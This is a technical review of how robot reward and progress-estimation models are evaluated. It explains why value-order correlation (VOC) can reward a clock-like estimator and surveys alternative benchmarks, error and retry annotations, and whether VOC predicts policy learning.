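Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol are general-purpose models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The others are reward models for robots. Flora learned from graded examples of partly completed tasks, and RoboMeter from progress labels and comparisons between attempts.

TOPReward-32B has a higher VOC than Claude Opus 5.5 and RoboMeter, but its results are much closer to the clock's. The forward half of Cycle-VOC repeats the ordinary VOC test, on which TOPReward-32B scored 93.6, so its Cycle-VOC of 25.3 means that it scored about 2 × 25.3 − 93.6 = −43 on the backward half. Its reward generally kept rising while the robot appeared to undo its work.

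The wording of the prompt could partly explain this. TOPReward's prompt asks whether the video shows a robot completing the task, and it already does when the backward half begins, so "True" would be a reasonable answer for the rest of the video. If the model gave that answer throughout the backward half, its reward would stay level and that half would score about 0. This could explain the backward-half scores of TOPReward-8B and RoboReward-8B, which work out at −4 and 3, but not the larger model's −43.

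A Cycle-VOC near 50 can mean that a model follows changes in only one direction, rather than half of the changes in both. A model whose output rises perfectly and then stays at its maximum gets 1 for one half and 0 for the other, which gives a score of 50.

Ordinary VOC can also miss large changes in how a model responds to regression. When Liu and colleagues switched robots, TOPReward-32B's Cycle-VOC rose from 25.3 to 54.4, while its VOC stayed at about 94.

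### Memory and the present scene

Passing the backward test doesn't require much understanding of time. LIV scores each frame separately, so a frame gets the same value whether the video plays forward or backward. Its VOC and Cycle-VOC are both 8.33. A better model of this kind could get a perfect score on both metrics if no scene in the task repeated. It would fail on a task with repeated scenes, such as the earlier wiping example.

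RoboMeter has almost this pattern, scoring 89.4 on Cycle-VOC and 2.4 on Memory-VOC, although it receives eight frames from the video so far. Receiving earlier frames evidently doesn't ensure that a model uses them well. RynnValue-4B, which estimates the time left until completion and also receives eight frames, scores 81.7 on Cycle-VOC and −23.9 on Memory-VOC.

The two tests are more informative together because a clock fails Cycle-VOC and a model without memory fails Memory-VOC. Only GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora score above 80 on both. The prompt may explain part of GPT-6.1 Sol's scores, since it includes instructions to keep credit for completed work and to lower the estimate if the robot undoes that work, which comes close to describing the two tests. But Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 received the same prompt and did far worse on Memory-VOC, so the prompt can't explain everything.

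A model can still pass all three tests without using any information about the task. For any successful recording, a clock that counts up until it detects that the video is running backward, and then counts down, would score 100 on VOC, Cycle-VOC and Memory-VOC. To rule this out, researchers have to change the goal and see whether the predictions change.

### Same video, different instruction

Liu and colleagues do this with a measure called Task Grounding Accuracy. They calculate how much the value rises from the start to the finish of a successful recording, first with the correct instruction and then with wrong ones. The model passes only if the correct instruction produces a larger rise than every wrong one. In the easier version, the wrong instructions belong to other tasks. In the harder version, they are four edits of the correct instruction, which change the object, the action, the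 place or some other requirement. A model that outputs random numbers passes the harder version about one time in five.

Robo-Dopamine 2.0-8B passes the test 1.2% of the time, although its VOC is 93.1 and its Cycle-VOC is 93.7. It does worse than chance because a tie counts as a failure, and the edited and correct instructions produced exactly the same rise in 64% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the type of edit.

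This happens because Robo-Dopamine receives images of the start and end of a reference demonstration, which Liu and colleagues left unchanged when they edited the instruction. The model had two conflicting descriptions of the goal and mostly followed the images. Relying on the images may do no harm when the demonstration and the instruction agree, but it would matter if someone gave the robot a new instruction and expected the reward to follow it.

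Models that respond to the instruction can still respond wrongly. GPT-6.1 Sol has a VOC of 98.5 but passes the harder version only 46.7% of the time. It prefers the correct instruction in 94% of comparisons when the edit changes the action, but only 61% when the edit changes the object. Flora has the best result at 69.5%.

Different ways of measuring sensitivity to instructions can also rank models in opposite orders. Chen and colleagues compared 20 recordings with 20 instructions and rescaled the table of rewards so that each row and each column added up to 1. The correct pair's share averaged 42% for TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B and 15% for RoboMeter, compared with 5% by chance. But in RoboValue's easier version, RoboMeter passes 82% of the time and TOPReward-8B only 57%.

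The tasks differed, but the scale of the outputs may also explain part of the disagreement. The method of Chen and colleagues gives higher scores for larger differences between outputs, while Liu and colleagues count only which output is higher. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to every correct pair and 0.5 to every wrong one. A correct pair then scores higher than all 19 wrong pairs but gets only 0.9/(0.9 + 19 × 0.5), or 9%, of the total.

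A reward should also stay the same when the wording of an instruction changes but its meaning doesn't. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests vision-language reward models for this by paraphrasing instructions. VOC could easily miss a reward's sensitivity to wording. If "put the cup on the shelf" produced values from 0 to 0.9 and "place the cup on the shelf" produced values from 0 to 0.3, both curves could rise at every step and score 1. But a robot comparing attempts made under the two wordings would treat one as far more successful than the other.

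### Errors and corrections

The recordings so far all show successful attempts, but Liu and colleagues also test whether a model detects when something goes wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol does well when the test compares only final results. In pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful attempt at the same task, it gives the successful attempt the higher final value 90.4% of the time, compared with 59.8% for TOPReward-32B and 51.3% for the clock.

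The last figure looks very different from the 0.965 that Chen and colleagues report for TOPReward-32B on a closely related measure, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure. They combined several prompts and added a direct question about the complete video, whereas RoboValue uses the plain reward at the end. The two evaluations also used different failures. At least for the plain reward, a high VOC didn't ensure that the model could recognise a finished task.

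Finding when an error began is harder for all the models. RoboValue takes the start of the largest fall in a model's values as its estimate. GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates are wrong by an average of 29.7% of the video's length, only slightly better than the 32.2% for random values. Flora has the lowest error among the models without a demonstration, at 25.5%. The clock's values never fall, so it gets the largest possible error for each video, 72.4% on average.

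The recovery test compares three continuations of the same initial error, in which the robot carries on without correcting it, corrects it, or tries to correct it and fails. A model passes only if its values move in the right direction at every stage. If the direction were random at each stage, the model would pass a two-stage test 25% of the time and a three-stage test 12.5% of the time.

| After the initial error, the robot | Values should | Coin toss | GPT-6.1 Sol |
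|---|---|---|---|
| carries on | fall, then not rise | 25% | 23.4% |
| corrects the error | fall, rise, rise | 12.5% | 42.7% |
| tries and fails to correct it | fall, rise, fall | 12.5% | 31.5% |
| Average | | 16.7% | 32.5% |

GPT-6.1 Sol does best when most of the required changes are upward. Its values rise after 89% of successful corrections, but values based only on elapsed time would rise after all of them. After failed corrections, its values fall only 48% of the time. The model therefore seems to have some of the upward bias that the elapsed-time shortcut produces, even though it follows reversed videos very well.

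The difference may arise partly because a reversed video undoes everything the robot did, while an error can be as small as a cup standing slightly off its mark. The scoring is also strict, because a model that was right 80% of the time at each of three independent stages would pass only 51% of the tests. The rule that values must rise during a correction that later fails is also questionable. If value means expected return, a model that correctly predicted the failure need not raise its estimate.

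These objections don't make VOC a better guide to this ability. RoboFAC, a model built to analyse robot failures, has the highest recovery score among the models without a demonstration (33.8) but a VOC of only 20.4, so someone choosing a model by VOC would have rejected it.

### Steady values and the overall ranking

RoboValue's remaining measures take into account the sizes of the changes in value, which VOC ignores. Value Stability is high when a model's values move steadily in one direction without long flat stretches. It divides the net change over a video by the total of all rises and falls, then multiplies the result by the share of the time in which the value is changing. If a model's value goes from 0 to 1 but falls by 0.5 along the way, it rises by 1.5 in total, so the ratio before that multiplication is 1/(1.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

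GPT-6.1 Sol scores only 19 out of 100 on this measure, despite its nearly perfect VOC. Small movements up and down barely affect VOC, but they matter if a robot receives each change as a reward.

Cross-Solution Value Consistency measures whether a subtask, such as placing a teacup, adds about the same value early or late in a task that the robot can do in more than one order. In a tea-set task, Robo-Dopamine 2.0-8B assigned much more value to placing the cup last than to placing it first. Its consistency score for the whole task was −41 on a scale from −100 to 100. If developers used such differences to weight training data, they would give more weight to the same action because of its place in the sequence.

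A clock scores 100 for stability because its output rises in a straight line, and 75 for consistency because its credit for a subtask depends only on how long the subtask takes. No real model in the benchmark matches it on either measure. Liu and colleagues therefore advise reading these scores together with the tests of progress.

VOC counts for only 2% of the overall score, because it makes up 10% of the score for tracking progress, which makes up 20% of the overall score. The backward half of Cycle-VOC counts for 10% of the overall score and Memory-VOC for 8%. Flora ranks first among the models without a demonstration, with 53.0, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol with 48.3, even though GPT-6.1 Sol has the higher VOC.

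The clock would rank first by VOC alone, but with the published weights its overall score would be about −9.3, on a scale where random outputs score close to 0. It would rank just above VLAC-2B, which has the lowest score of the 17 models without a demonstration, at −9.5.

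## What happens when the demonstration contains mistakes and retries?

A successful demonstration can include pauses, failed grasps and second attempts. When the robot loses progress, as in the earlier example of the slipping cup, a correct estimate falls, and this lowers VOC.

A mistake lowers the score of an accurate progress estimate more when the robot loses more work. Suppose a robot makes steady progress through a 30-frame video, except that a slip after frame 15 forces it to redo the previous five frames of work. An exact estimate of progress has a Spearman's rho of 0.98 with frame order. If the slip forces the robot to start again from the beginning, the exact estimate scores 0.50. A model that only counts frames scores 1 in both cases.

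The frequency of such mistakes varies widely. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) marked every empty grasp and dropped object in 3,156 successful recordings. These errors take up less than 0.1% of the frames between the start and completion of a parcel-handling task, and about 3% in a task with medicine bottles. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied a larger collection of robot recordings and found a stall or setback in about 30% of the successful ones (7,663 of 25,592), though many of these recordings show learned policies being evaluated, not expert demonstrators.

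### How far should the estimate fall?

To penalize a model for missing a mistake, researchers need to decide what the correct curve looks like. Wang and colleagues give each stage of a task a fixed share of the progress. If progress was rising by $\alpha$ per frame and had reached $v$ when an error of $L$ frames began, their target falls during the error by

$$\beta = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{v}{L}\right)$$

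per frame. It then rises fast enough to reach the end of the stage on time. The second term only stops progress from going below zero, so a longer error usually costs more.

*Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule. In one of its tasks, a robot assembles a model airplane in nine subtasks, and the seventh is to insert a screw. When the robot is halfway through that subtask, progress is 6.5/9. If it then drops the screw, progress immediately falls to 6/9, because the robot has lost its work on the screw but not the six finished subtasks.

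The two rules can disagree by a lot. Suppose the robot takes 20 seconds to get halfway through inserting the screw, then makes an error that lasts two seconds. Wang and colleagues' rule would lower progress only to 6.45/9, a tenth as far as the other rule would. Resetting makes more sense for a dropped screw, since the drop takes a moment but undoes the whole attempt. The gradual rule may work better for a cloth that slowly slides out of place.

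Both rules agree that progress should fall, so a test that checks only the direction of the change doesn't have to choose between them.

### Correcting time labels with other recordings

Labels based on elapsed time can also differ for the same state, as with the earlier videos of 50 and 100 frames. *SARM* (2025) reports that a fully flattened shirt can get a progress label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. *UR-VC* uses this variation to correct the labels without human annotation. For each frame, the method:

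1. searches every other recording for the most similar image, considering only frames whose time label is within 0.3 of the original one
2. discards matches with a similarity below 0.90, as measured by a general-purpose image network
3. replaces the original label with the average time label of the remaining matches.

Suppose a grasp slips 60% of the way through a recording and the cloth wrinkles again. If other recordings show similarly wrinkled cloth at 40%, 45% and 50% of their length, the corrected label is 0.45.

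The researchers tried this on 150 recordings of a two-armed robot flattening and folding clothes, in which 98% of frames had at least one match. After the 13.4% of frames mentioned earlier, the corrected label fell by more than 0.02 over the next 5% of the recording, or about 1.7 seconds. The corrected labels still had a correlation of 0.98 with time, so a model that reproduced them exactly would have a VOC of about 0.98, only slightly below a clock's perfect score.

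Like the local errors discussed earlier, these setbacks barely affect a global rank score. Pairs of frames within 5% of the video's length of each other make up only about 10% of all pairs, so a model could get all of them wrong and still have a pairwise accuracy of about 90%. But when researchers weight a robot's training data by changes in value, the comparisons that matter are mostly between frames a second or two apart.

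The 0.98 correlation isn't good evidence that the corrections are right, either. The researchers acknowledge that a high correlation is expected because no label can move by more than 0.3. Even a method that ignored the images and averaged many random labels from the permitted range would produce labels with a correlation of about 0.99 with time.

The 13.4% figure also doesn't measure how often the robot lost progress, because the recordings have no ground-truth progress to compare with. The researchers show a convincing example in which a slip wrinkles a garment again and the corrected label drops, but they don't report how many of the other drops in the labels a person would confirm. Some could come from bad matches, particularly when two similar-looking scenes belong to different stages of the task.

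The researchers also tested the labels by training a robot policy. They marked the 20% of frames with the largest gains in corrected progress as good examples, and told the policy to act as in those examples. It folded the garment in 142 of 180 trials, compared with 131 for a policy trained without any marks. If the two policies were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in six. Eight of the 11 extra successes came from one of the six table coverings. Because the baseline had no marks, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the correction from that of telling the policy which examples to follow.

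### Comparing whole attempts

Failed attempts have no obvious progress labels, but it's often easy to say which of two attempts went better. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained RoboMeter, one of the reward models in the last section, on both kinds of information. For expert recordings, the model learns to predict elapsed time as a share of the total. It also learns to choose the better of two videos, using three kinds of pairs:

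- a better and a worse attempt at the same task, such as a success and a failure
- a video that matches the instruction and one that shows a different task
- an expert video and a version of it that partly or wholly runs backward.

The training set has over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robots. Liang and colleagues tested the model on 976 new recordings from three institutions, and compared it with six other reward models. RoboMeter had the highest VOC, 0.94, ahead of 0.88 for RoboReward. (They calculate VOC as Pearson's correlation, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Spearman scores.)

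They also used Kendall's tau to check whether the final rewards put failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task in the right order. Training the model in three ways gave very different results on the two measures:

| Training | VOC | Tau between attempts | Average gap in final reward between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
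| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Tau doubled while VOC barely changed, so anyone choosing between these versions by VOC would have missed most of the improvement. In another experiment, choosing by VOC would have meant picking the worse model. After training on a dataset of robot failures, a general-purpose model had a VOC of 0.73 and a tau of 0.10. RoboMeter, without training on that dataset, had a lower VOC of 0.65 but a tau of 0.44.

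Liang and colleagues also used RoboMeter to detect failures by looking for inconsistencies in its rewards over time. They tested it on 30 successful and 70 failed attempts at seven tasks. Half the failures were irreversible, such as spills, and in the other half the robot stalled or stopped too early. RoboMeter's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini.

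These scores are hard to interpret. If F1 measures how well a model finds failures, a detector that called all 100 attempts failures would score about 0.82. But Liang and colleagues may have used a different definition. They write that VLAC, another baseline, flags failures too often, yet its F1 is 0 on five of the seven tasks. If F1 measured how well a model finds failures, VLAC would score above 0 on any task where it caught even one.

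RoboMeter's rewards did help a real robot learn, raising a policy's success rate on one task from 20% to 85%. With RoboReward's rewards, the rate was 55%, with 20 trials for each figure. However, comparing whole attempts doesn't show when the worse one went wrong. Liang and colleagues add that RoboMeter processes only a sample of frames, so it can miss earlier events in long tasks, and that it can't detect a weak grip until the consequences are visible.

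### Marking the retries

*Beyond Monotonic Progress* trains its model, ReTVL, with more precise information about when mistakes happen. Annotators mark the moment when a person starts to correct a mistake, for example by reopening the gripper after missing a block. ReTVL learns ordinary time labels away from these moments. Near them, it learns from pairs of frames to predict values that fall as the retry approaches and rise again afterwards.

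Annotators don't have to mark when the mistake began, which is much harder to judge than when the correction began. When three people marked the same events, their times differed by an average of 0.19 seconds for the start of the correction, 0.51 seconds for the start of the mistake, and 0.66 seconds for the end of the recovery.

The researchers tested ReTVL on four tasks with a real robot arm: picking up a spoon, stacking blocks, folding a towel and using a drawer. For each task, they used 30 recordings for training and another 20 for testing. They calculated VOC only on clean successes. On the recordings with retries, they checked how often the value at the retry was below its average over the previous one second, and how often it was below its average over the next one second.

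The last row of this table isn't from their experiment, but follows from the definitions:

| Model | VOC | Higher before the retry | Higher after the retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 33% | 92% |
| RoboMeter | 0.994 | 9% | 83% |
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 30% | 85% |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 74% | 97% |
| Clock | 1 | 0% | 100% |

RoboMeter has the highest VOC of the real models, but its value fell before only 9% of the retries. Random values would fall about half the time, so all three baselines seem to be biased upward. Their high scores after the retry are not evidence that they detected the recovery, since a clock, whose value always rises, scores 100%.

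RoboMeter's result is surprising because its training included reversed videos, and it did very well on such videos in the last section. But real mistakes can be much smaller than the changes in a reversed video. Wang and colleagues also point out that reversed videos can show physically implausible movements and may not resemble real mistakes and recoveries.

Two further measures are based on the size of the falls. The first is the share of retries with an unusually large fall nearby. ReTVL scored 87%, and RECAP-Value, the best baseline, scored 72%. A value that jumps up and down at random could also score well on this measure, so the second measures whether the largest falls are near retries and not elsewhere. ReTVL scored 0.80 out of 1, and the best baseline scored 0.37.

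RECAP-Value is the fairest baseline because it was trained on the same recordings and from the same starting point as ReTVL, but to predict the number of steps left until success. TOPReward and RoboMeter were not trained on these tasks. Even against RECAP-Value, part of ReTVL's advantage comes from the choice of measures, which test for the same fall and rise around a marked retry that ReTVL was trained to produce.

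The researchers then trained a version of ReTVL directly on a progress curve with artificial drops around the retries, instead of on pairs of frames. Its VOC rose to 0.994, but the share of retries with a higher value before them fell from 74% to 49%. Training only on the pairs lowered VOC to 0.929 and raised the share to 79%. Choosing the version with the highest VOC would therefore select the one that was worst at detecting mistakes.

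To test whether this affects a robot's performance, the researchers trained policies on examples weighted by how much the value rose. Policies trained on equally weighted examples succeeded in 33 of 80 trials, compared with 50 using RECAP-Value's weights and 64 using ReTVL's. The average weight on actions that people had marked as bad was 0.54 with RECAP-Value and 0.11 with ReTVL, where 1 means no reduction. The researchers didn't train policies with RoboMeter's weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much its insensitivity to retries would have lowered the success rate.

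The retry measures also cover only short mistakes that the demonstrator quickly fixed. The annotators left out collisions, long detours such as picking up the wrong object, corrections that didn't work, and objects that fell out of reach. ReTVL could do badly on all of these and still have the same scores.

### Learning from stalls and setbacks

Nie and colleagues include recordings in which the robot never recovers. Their annotators mark four kinds of events, each of which limits what the progress estimate should do:

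| Event | Compared with an earlier reference moment, progress should |
|---|---|
| Stall | stay about the same |
| Setback and recovery | fall, then return |
| No further progress | never go higher |
| Setback without recovery | fall and stay lower |

An event has to involve the state of the task, not just the robot's movements. If the robot reaches for a cup and misses, that isn't a setback, because it wasn't holding the cup yet.

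The annotations give the direction of a change but no numbers. For a setback with a recovery, the training penalty is

$$\big[\,p_t - \min(p_a, p_r) + m\,\big]_+^2$$

where $p_t$ is the estimate during the setback, $p_a$ and $p_r$ are the estimates before it and after the recovery, $m$ is a margin, and the bracket counts as zero if it is negative. If the estimates before and after are 0.6 and 0.7 and the margin is 0.1, the penalty is zero only when the estimate during the setback is 0.5 or lower. Normal successful recordings still supply time labels, which give the model a scale from 0 to 1.

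In the most informative experiment, Nie and colleagues started from the same model each time and varied only its further training. They then used each resulting model to give a simulated robot extra reward on four tasks. The success rate, averaged over the policy's training, was 36.7% with time labels and event annotations, and 19.6% with time labels alone. Adding comparisons between whole attempts, as RoboMeter does, gave 19.4%, so the comparisons didn't help here. Another version used the same mix of recordings but switched off the penalty, and it reached only 19.1%, so the gain came from the event annotations and not from the additional recordings.

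The version trained on the event annotations without time labels got the direction of change right more often than any other, in 59% of comparisons on recordings with an unrecovered setback, but its estimates varied by an average of only 0.002 within a recording, far too little to guide a robot. The version trained with both kinds of labels was right in 54% of comparisons, and its estimates varied by 0.51. A local score that checks only the direction of changes can therefore miss that they are too small, just as VOC can. Even the most useful version, at 54%, often failed to register a setback.

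On 40 simulated tasks, policies trained with the full model succeeded 62.5% of the time on average, compared with 48.0% for those trained with RoboMeter, another reward model, and 44.4% for those rewarded only for success. On real robots, after 30 minutes of training, success rates with the full model were 60.0% on three insertion tasks and 90.0% on three other tasks, compared with 37.8% and 81.7% with RoboMeter.

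These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the event annotations, because the full model also has a newer underlying network than RoboMeter and different early training. Nie and colleagues tested the model on ten of the simulated tasks without the training stage that uses their large annotated dataset. The success rate fell only from 72.2% to 70.1%, still well above RoboMeter's 60.6%. However, this version had still learned from a smaller set of annotated attempts at the target tasks.

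### Filtering, annotating or scoring local changes

The simplest way to keep VOC fair is to calculate it only on successful recordings without mistakes or retries. Someone has to watch the videos to find these, because success labels aren't enough. In the dataset of Wang and colleagues, every recording with a mistake also ends in success. Using VOC to pick the recordings would tend to remove those on which the model correctly lowers its estimate.

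Filtering also discards information. In Nie and colleagues' collection, it would remove 30% of the successes and all of the failures. A robot that never sees a recovery in training is less likely to learn one, which is presumably why *UR-VC*'s policy training data included 1,795 recordings made specifically to show recoveries.

The cost of annotation depends on what people have to mark:

| Annotation | Time |
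|---|---|
| Start of each retry (*Beyond Monotonic Progress*) | 43 seconds per recording |
| Events in five imperfect recordings (Nie and colleagues) | about 1 minute in total |
| Subtask boundaries (Cao and colleagues) | 1.1 minutes per minute of video |
| Subtask boundaries and poor or failed actions (Cao and colleagues) | 1.5 minutes per minute of video |
| Numerical progress scores (Cao and colleagues) | 2.6 minutes per minute of video |

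Only the last three rows are directly comparable, because Cao and colleagues measured them in one study with 12 annotators and 100 recordings. Numerical scores took the longest to assign, and reviewers accepted only 76% of them without changes, compared with 90% of the labels that marked both boundaries and poor or failed actions. *ARM* (2026) avoids numerical scores for the same reason. Its annotators only label whether the robot made progress, lost progress or did neither between two moments.

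Annotating a large dataset takes more work than these times suggest. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, annotate their recordings first, but people still annotated every retained recording independently. On one part of the dataset, the model's annotation of the main type of event matched the human one in 88% of recordings. When reviewers settled 1,370 doubtful cases, they agreed with the human annotation in 79% and with the model's in 17%.

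Scoring local changes takes much less work, because people only have to annotate the test recordings. At 43 seconds per recording, marking the retries in 20 recordings takes about 14 minutes. Estimated value can also reveal mistakes without any annotation. *To Err is Robotic* (2024) describes a method that raises an alarm when the estimated value has risen too little over the last few steps. In one example, the alarm went off three times, each time just after a plastic lime had slipped from the robot's gripper.

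Unless the mistakes in a recording are marked, a researcher can't tell a justified fall in value from noise. On clean recordings every fall is an error, so researchers can count falls there without marking retries, as VIP does with its "bumps". But a value that only tracks elapsed time never falls, so researchers also need to test on at least some recordings where the value should fall.

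## Does a high score predict a better policy?

A developer who picks the reward model with the highest VOC hopes that a robot trained on its outputs will do the task better. Ma and colleagues claim that VOC has "strong predictive power" for how well policies learn. Their most direct evidence comes from seven tasks on a real two-armed robot.

### Seven tasks on a real robot

For each task, Ma and colleagues trained two policies to imitate the same successful recordings. One policy gave every recorded action equal weight. The other used the weights described earlier, $\exp(\tau(v_{k+1}-v_k))$, so an action counted for more if the predicted progress rose sharply after it. The predictions came from a vision-language model with one worked example in the prompt. The robot then tried each task ten times with each policy. (The fractions in the table are presumably partial credit.)

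| Task | Average VOC | Successes, equal weights | Successes, weighted by value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over a banana | 0.73 | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| Fold a dress | 0.66 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Close a laptop | 0.59 | 6.5 | 9 | +2.5 |
| Put a bowl in a rack | 0.57 | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Hand over a pen | 0.43 | 0 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Remove gears | 0.19 | 7 | 4.67 | −2.33 |
| Open a drawer | 0.09 | 6 | 4 | −2 |

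Ma and colleagues call the correlation between VOC and improvement clear, but they don't calculate it. Spearman's rho between the VOC column and the last column is 0.64. With only seven tasks, two unrelated columns would have a rho at least this high about 7% of the time. The individual changes are also noisy. For a policy that succeeds 60% of the time, the difference between two sets of ten trials has a standard deviation of about 2.2 successes, and the largest change in the table is 2.5.

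Most of the correlation comes from the two tasks with the lowest VOC. Without them, rho falls to 0.10. On both tasks, the overhead camera didn't show enough detail to tell how far the robot had got. The results therefore give some support for ignoring a model's values on a task where its VOC is close to zero, but they don't show that a VOC of 0.7 is better than one of 0.5.

The relationship also can't hold all the way up to a VOC of 1. A clock has a perfect VOC, but its output rises by the same amount at every step, so every action in a recording gets the same weight and the training is essentially ordinary imitation. The last column would then be about zero.

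Ma and colleagues also used VOC to choose recordings. They took the simulated attempts described earlier, about half of which had failed, and trained policies only on those with a VOC above a threshold. These policies did better than ones trained on all the attempts, whether the threshold was 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. This shows that VOC can help find good recordings when the model stays the same, which is different from finding a good model.

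A better test for that purpose would calculate VOC for many reward models and train policies with each on the same tasks. The pairwise comparisons in earlier sections give mixed results. RoboMeter had a higher VOC than RoboReward, and a real robot learned better from its rewards. But ReTVL and RECAP-Value had almost the same VOC, and policies trained with ReTVL's weights succeeded more often.

### Using the ranking as a reward

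The policies in Ma and colleagues' experiment learned only from recorded actions. A robot that learns by trial and error also reaches states that no expert visited, where VOC doesn't test the reward.

Yang and colleagues trained the ranking network of Rank2Reward on 20 demonstrations in a two-dimensional maze with two walls, then plotted its output for every position. The network gave high values to some areas that the expert had never entered, and an agent that always moved towards higher values wouldn't necessarily reach the goal.

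Their remedy is to penalize the robot for visiting different states from the expert. If $d^\pi(s)$ is the share of its time that the robot spends in state $s$, and $d^E(s)$ is the expert's share, the robot should maximize the average over its own states of

$$\log p(s) - \alpha \log\frac{d^\pi(s)}{d^E(s)}$$

where $p(s)$ is the ranking network's estimate that $s$ is further along than the start. These shares are hard to estimate from images, which is why Rank2Reward has the second network described earlier. If this classifier learns from equal numbers of expert and robot states, its estimate $q$ that a state is the expert's should approach $d^E/(d^E+d^\pi)$. The ratio $q/(1-q)$ then equals $d^E/d^\pi$, so the reward becomes the logarithm of the earlier formula:

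$$\log p(s) + \alpha\log\frac{q(s)}{1-q(s)}$$

If the robot spends nine times as long in a state as the expert does, then with $\alpha = 1$ the second term lowers the reward there by about 2.2. As the robot's behaviour approaches the expert's, $q$ approaches 0.5 and the second term approaches 0, which leaves only the ranking. Yang and colleagues therefore keep retraining the classifier while the robot learns, but train the ranking network only once.

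The tests used eight simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a standard benchmark. The complete method clearly beat every alternative, including the ranking without the classifier, on four tasks: hammering, opening a drawer, pressing a button and assembly. It did worse than a method based on matching whole trajectories on pushing and opening a door. Each result is an average over only three training runs.

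The ranking also seems to add something the classifier can't provide alone. On a real robot, Yang and colleagues compared Rank2Reward with GAIL, an established method that rewards the robot only for visiting states that a classifier mistakes for the expert's. Both methods learned to reach a target and push an object. GAIL failed to learn to open a drawer, draw, or push an object past an obstacle, and it left 60% of the objects on the table in a sweeping task. Rank2Reward learned all four of these tasks, with less than two hours of practice for each.

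*PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues) handles unfamiliar states without a separate classifier. Its network takes an initial, a current and a goal image, and predicts a normal distribution for the progress made so far. The reward is the mean minus a penalty for uncertainty. While the robot practises, the network keeps training on the usual time labels from expert videos, but on the robot's own attempts it is trained to output 0.9 times its current prediction. A prediction of 0.5 thus gets a target of 0.45, and seven such reductions alone would more than halve it. Training on the expert videos counteracts these reductions for states that look like the expert's.

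This "push-back" improved the results on six Meta-World tasks, especially hammering and opening a door. Without it, PROGRESSOR still beat all the other methods, including Rank2Reward, on reaching and opening a drawer. With push-back, the robot's return on the reaching task declined later in training. Ayalew and colleagues suggest that the robot had already learned the task by then, so the network was lowering its predictions for behaviour that was as good as the expert's. Rank2Reward's penalty should disappear when the robot matches the expert.

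### Rewarding progress or its change

Rank2Reward and PROGRESSOR reward the robot for how far along it appears to be, while VIP rewards the change in estimated progress from one step to the next. These two kinds of reward can favour different behaviour even when they use the same progress estimate $\phi$, which has only one VOC.

Suppose a run always lasts ten steps and there is no discounting. One robot reaches 0.9 progress on its first step and stays there. Another advances by 0.1 per step and completes the task on the last one. If the reward at each step is the current level of progress, the first robot earns 10 × 0.9 = 9 and the second earns 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1 = 5.5. If the reward is instead the change in progress, the intermediate values cancel out, so the first robot earns 0.9 and the second earns 1.

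The difference can disappear with discounting. In a run that never ends, the discounted sum of the changes is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(\phi_{t+1}-\phi_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi_{t+1} - \phi_0$$

The sum on the right is the return from rewarding the level after each step. Every run from the same starting point has the same $\phi_0$, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The choice between them matters much more when runs end, particularly if they end on success. Rewarding the level can then give the robot a reason not to finish, as in the earlier example of an agent that stops one step short of the goal.

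(The plain change isn't the same as potential-based shaping, which uses $\gamma\phi_{t+1}-\phi_t$ and accompanies another reward.)

Changes between steps are also much more sensitive to errors in the estimate. Suppose true progress rises by 0.01 per step over 100 steps, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The VOC is above 0.99 because the errors are small compared with the full range of 0 to 1. But the error in the change from one estimate to the next has a standard deviation of 0.028, nearly three times the true change. The estimate would therefore fall on about 36% of steps, giving the robot a negative reward although it had made progress. VOC is thus a better guide to the level of an estimate than to its changes, but Ma and colleagues used the changes to weight their data.

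Weighting recorded actions by the level of predicted progress can favor standing still over a good move. Ayalew and colleagues used this weighting in a test on four real-robot tasks, with 20 successful and 20 failed demonstrations of each. In the failed demonstrations of one task, the robot pushed a block halfway to the target and stopped. Standing still there, at a predicted progress of 0.5, gets a higher weight than a good first move at a predicted progress of 0. Weighting by the change in predicted progress would give the good move the higher weight.

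PROGRESSOR nevertheless had the best average success rate in this test. The vision-language model of Ma and colleagues did about as well as PROGRESSOR on two tasks, picking up a cup and closing a drawer, but much worse on the other two. VIP and R3M, which supplied changes in value instead of the values themselves, also did worse overall.

This doesn't show that levels make better weights, because the networks differ as well. The size of the weights also matters. Ayalew and colleagues used $\exp(0.1\,\hat r)$ for every method, where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward. A level that rises from 0 to 1 gives the last action about 11% more weight than the first. A change of 0.01 per step adds only 0.1% to an action's weight, which is nearly the same as weighting all actions equally. VIP and R3M measure distance in their own units, so their weights may have varied more than this, but using the same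 constant for every method didn't make the comparison equal.

### Rewarding the rank correlation itself

*Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) uses the evaluation score as the reward. The first of its two stages trains a vision-language model to put shuffled frames from expert videos in order. The model receives the first frame as an anchor and ranks the others. Its training reward is Spearman's rho between these ranks and the true order, or −1 if its answer is unusable.

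In the second stage, the model no longer changes, and an agent learns to act. Every 15 steps, the program takes the agent's last 15 frames, keeps the earliest as the anchor and shuffles the rest. The model ranks them, and the agent's reward is the rho between those ranks and the frames' actual order. To reduce noise, the program averages the results of two shuffles. On all other steps, the reward is 0.

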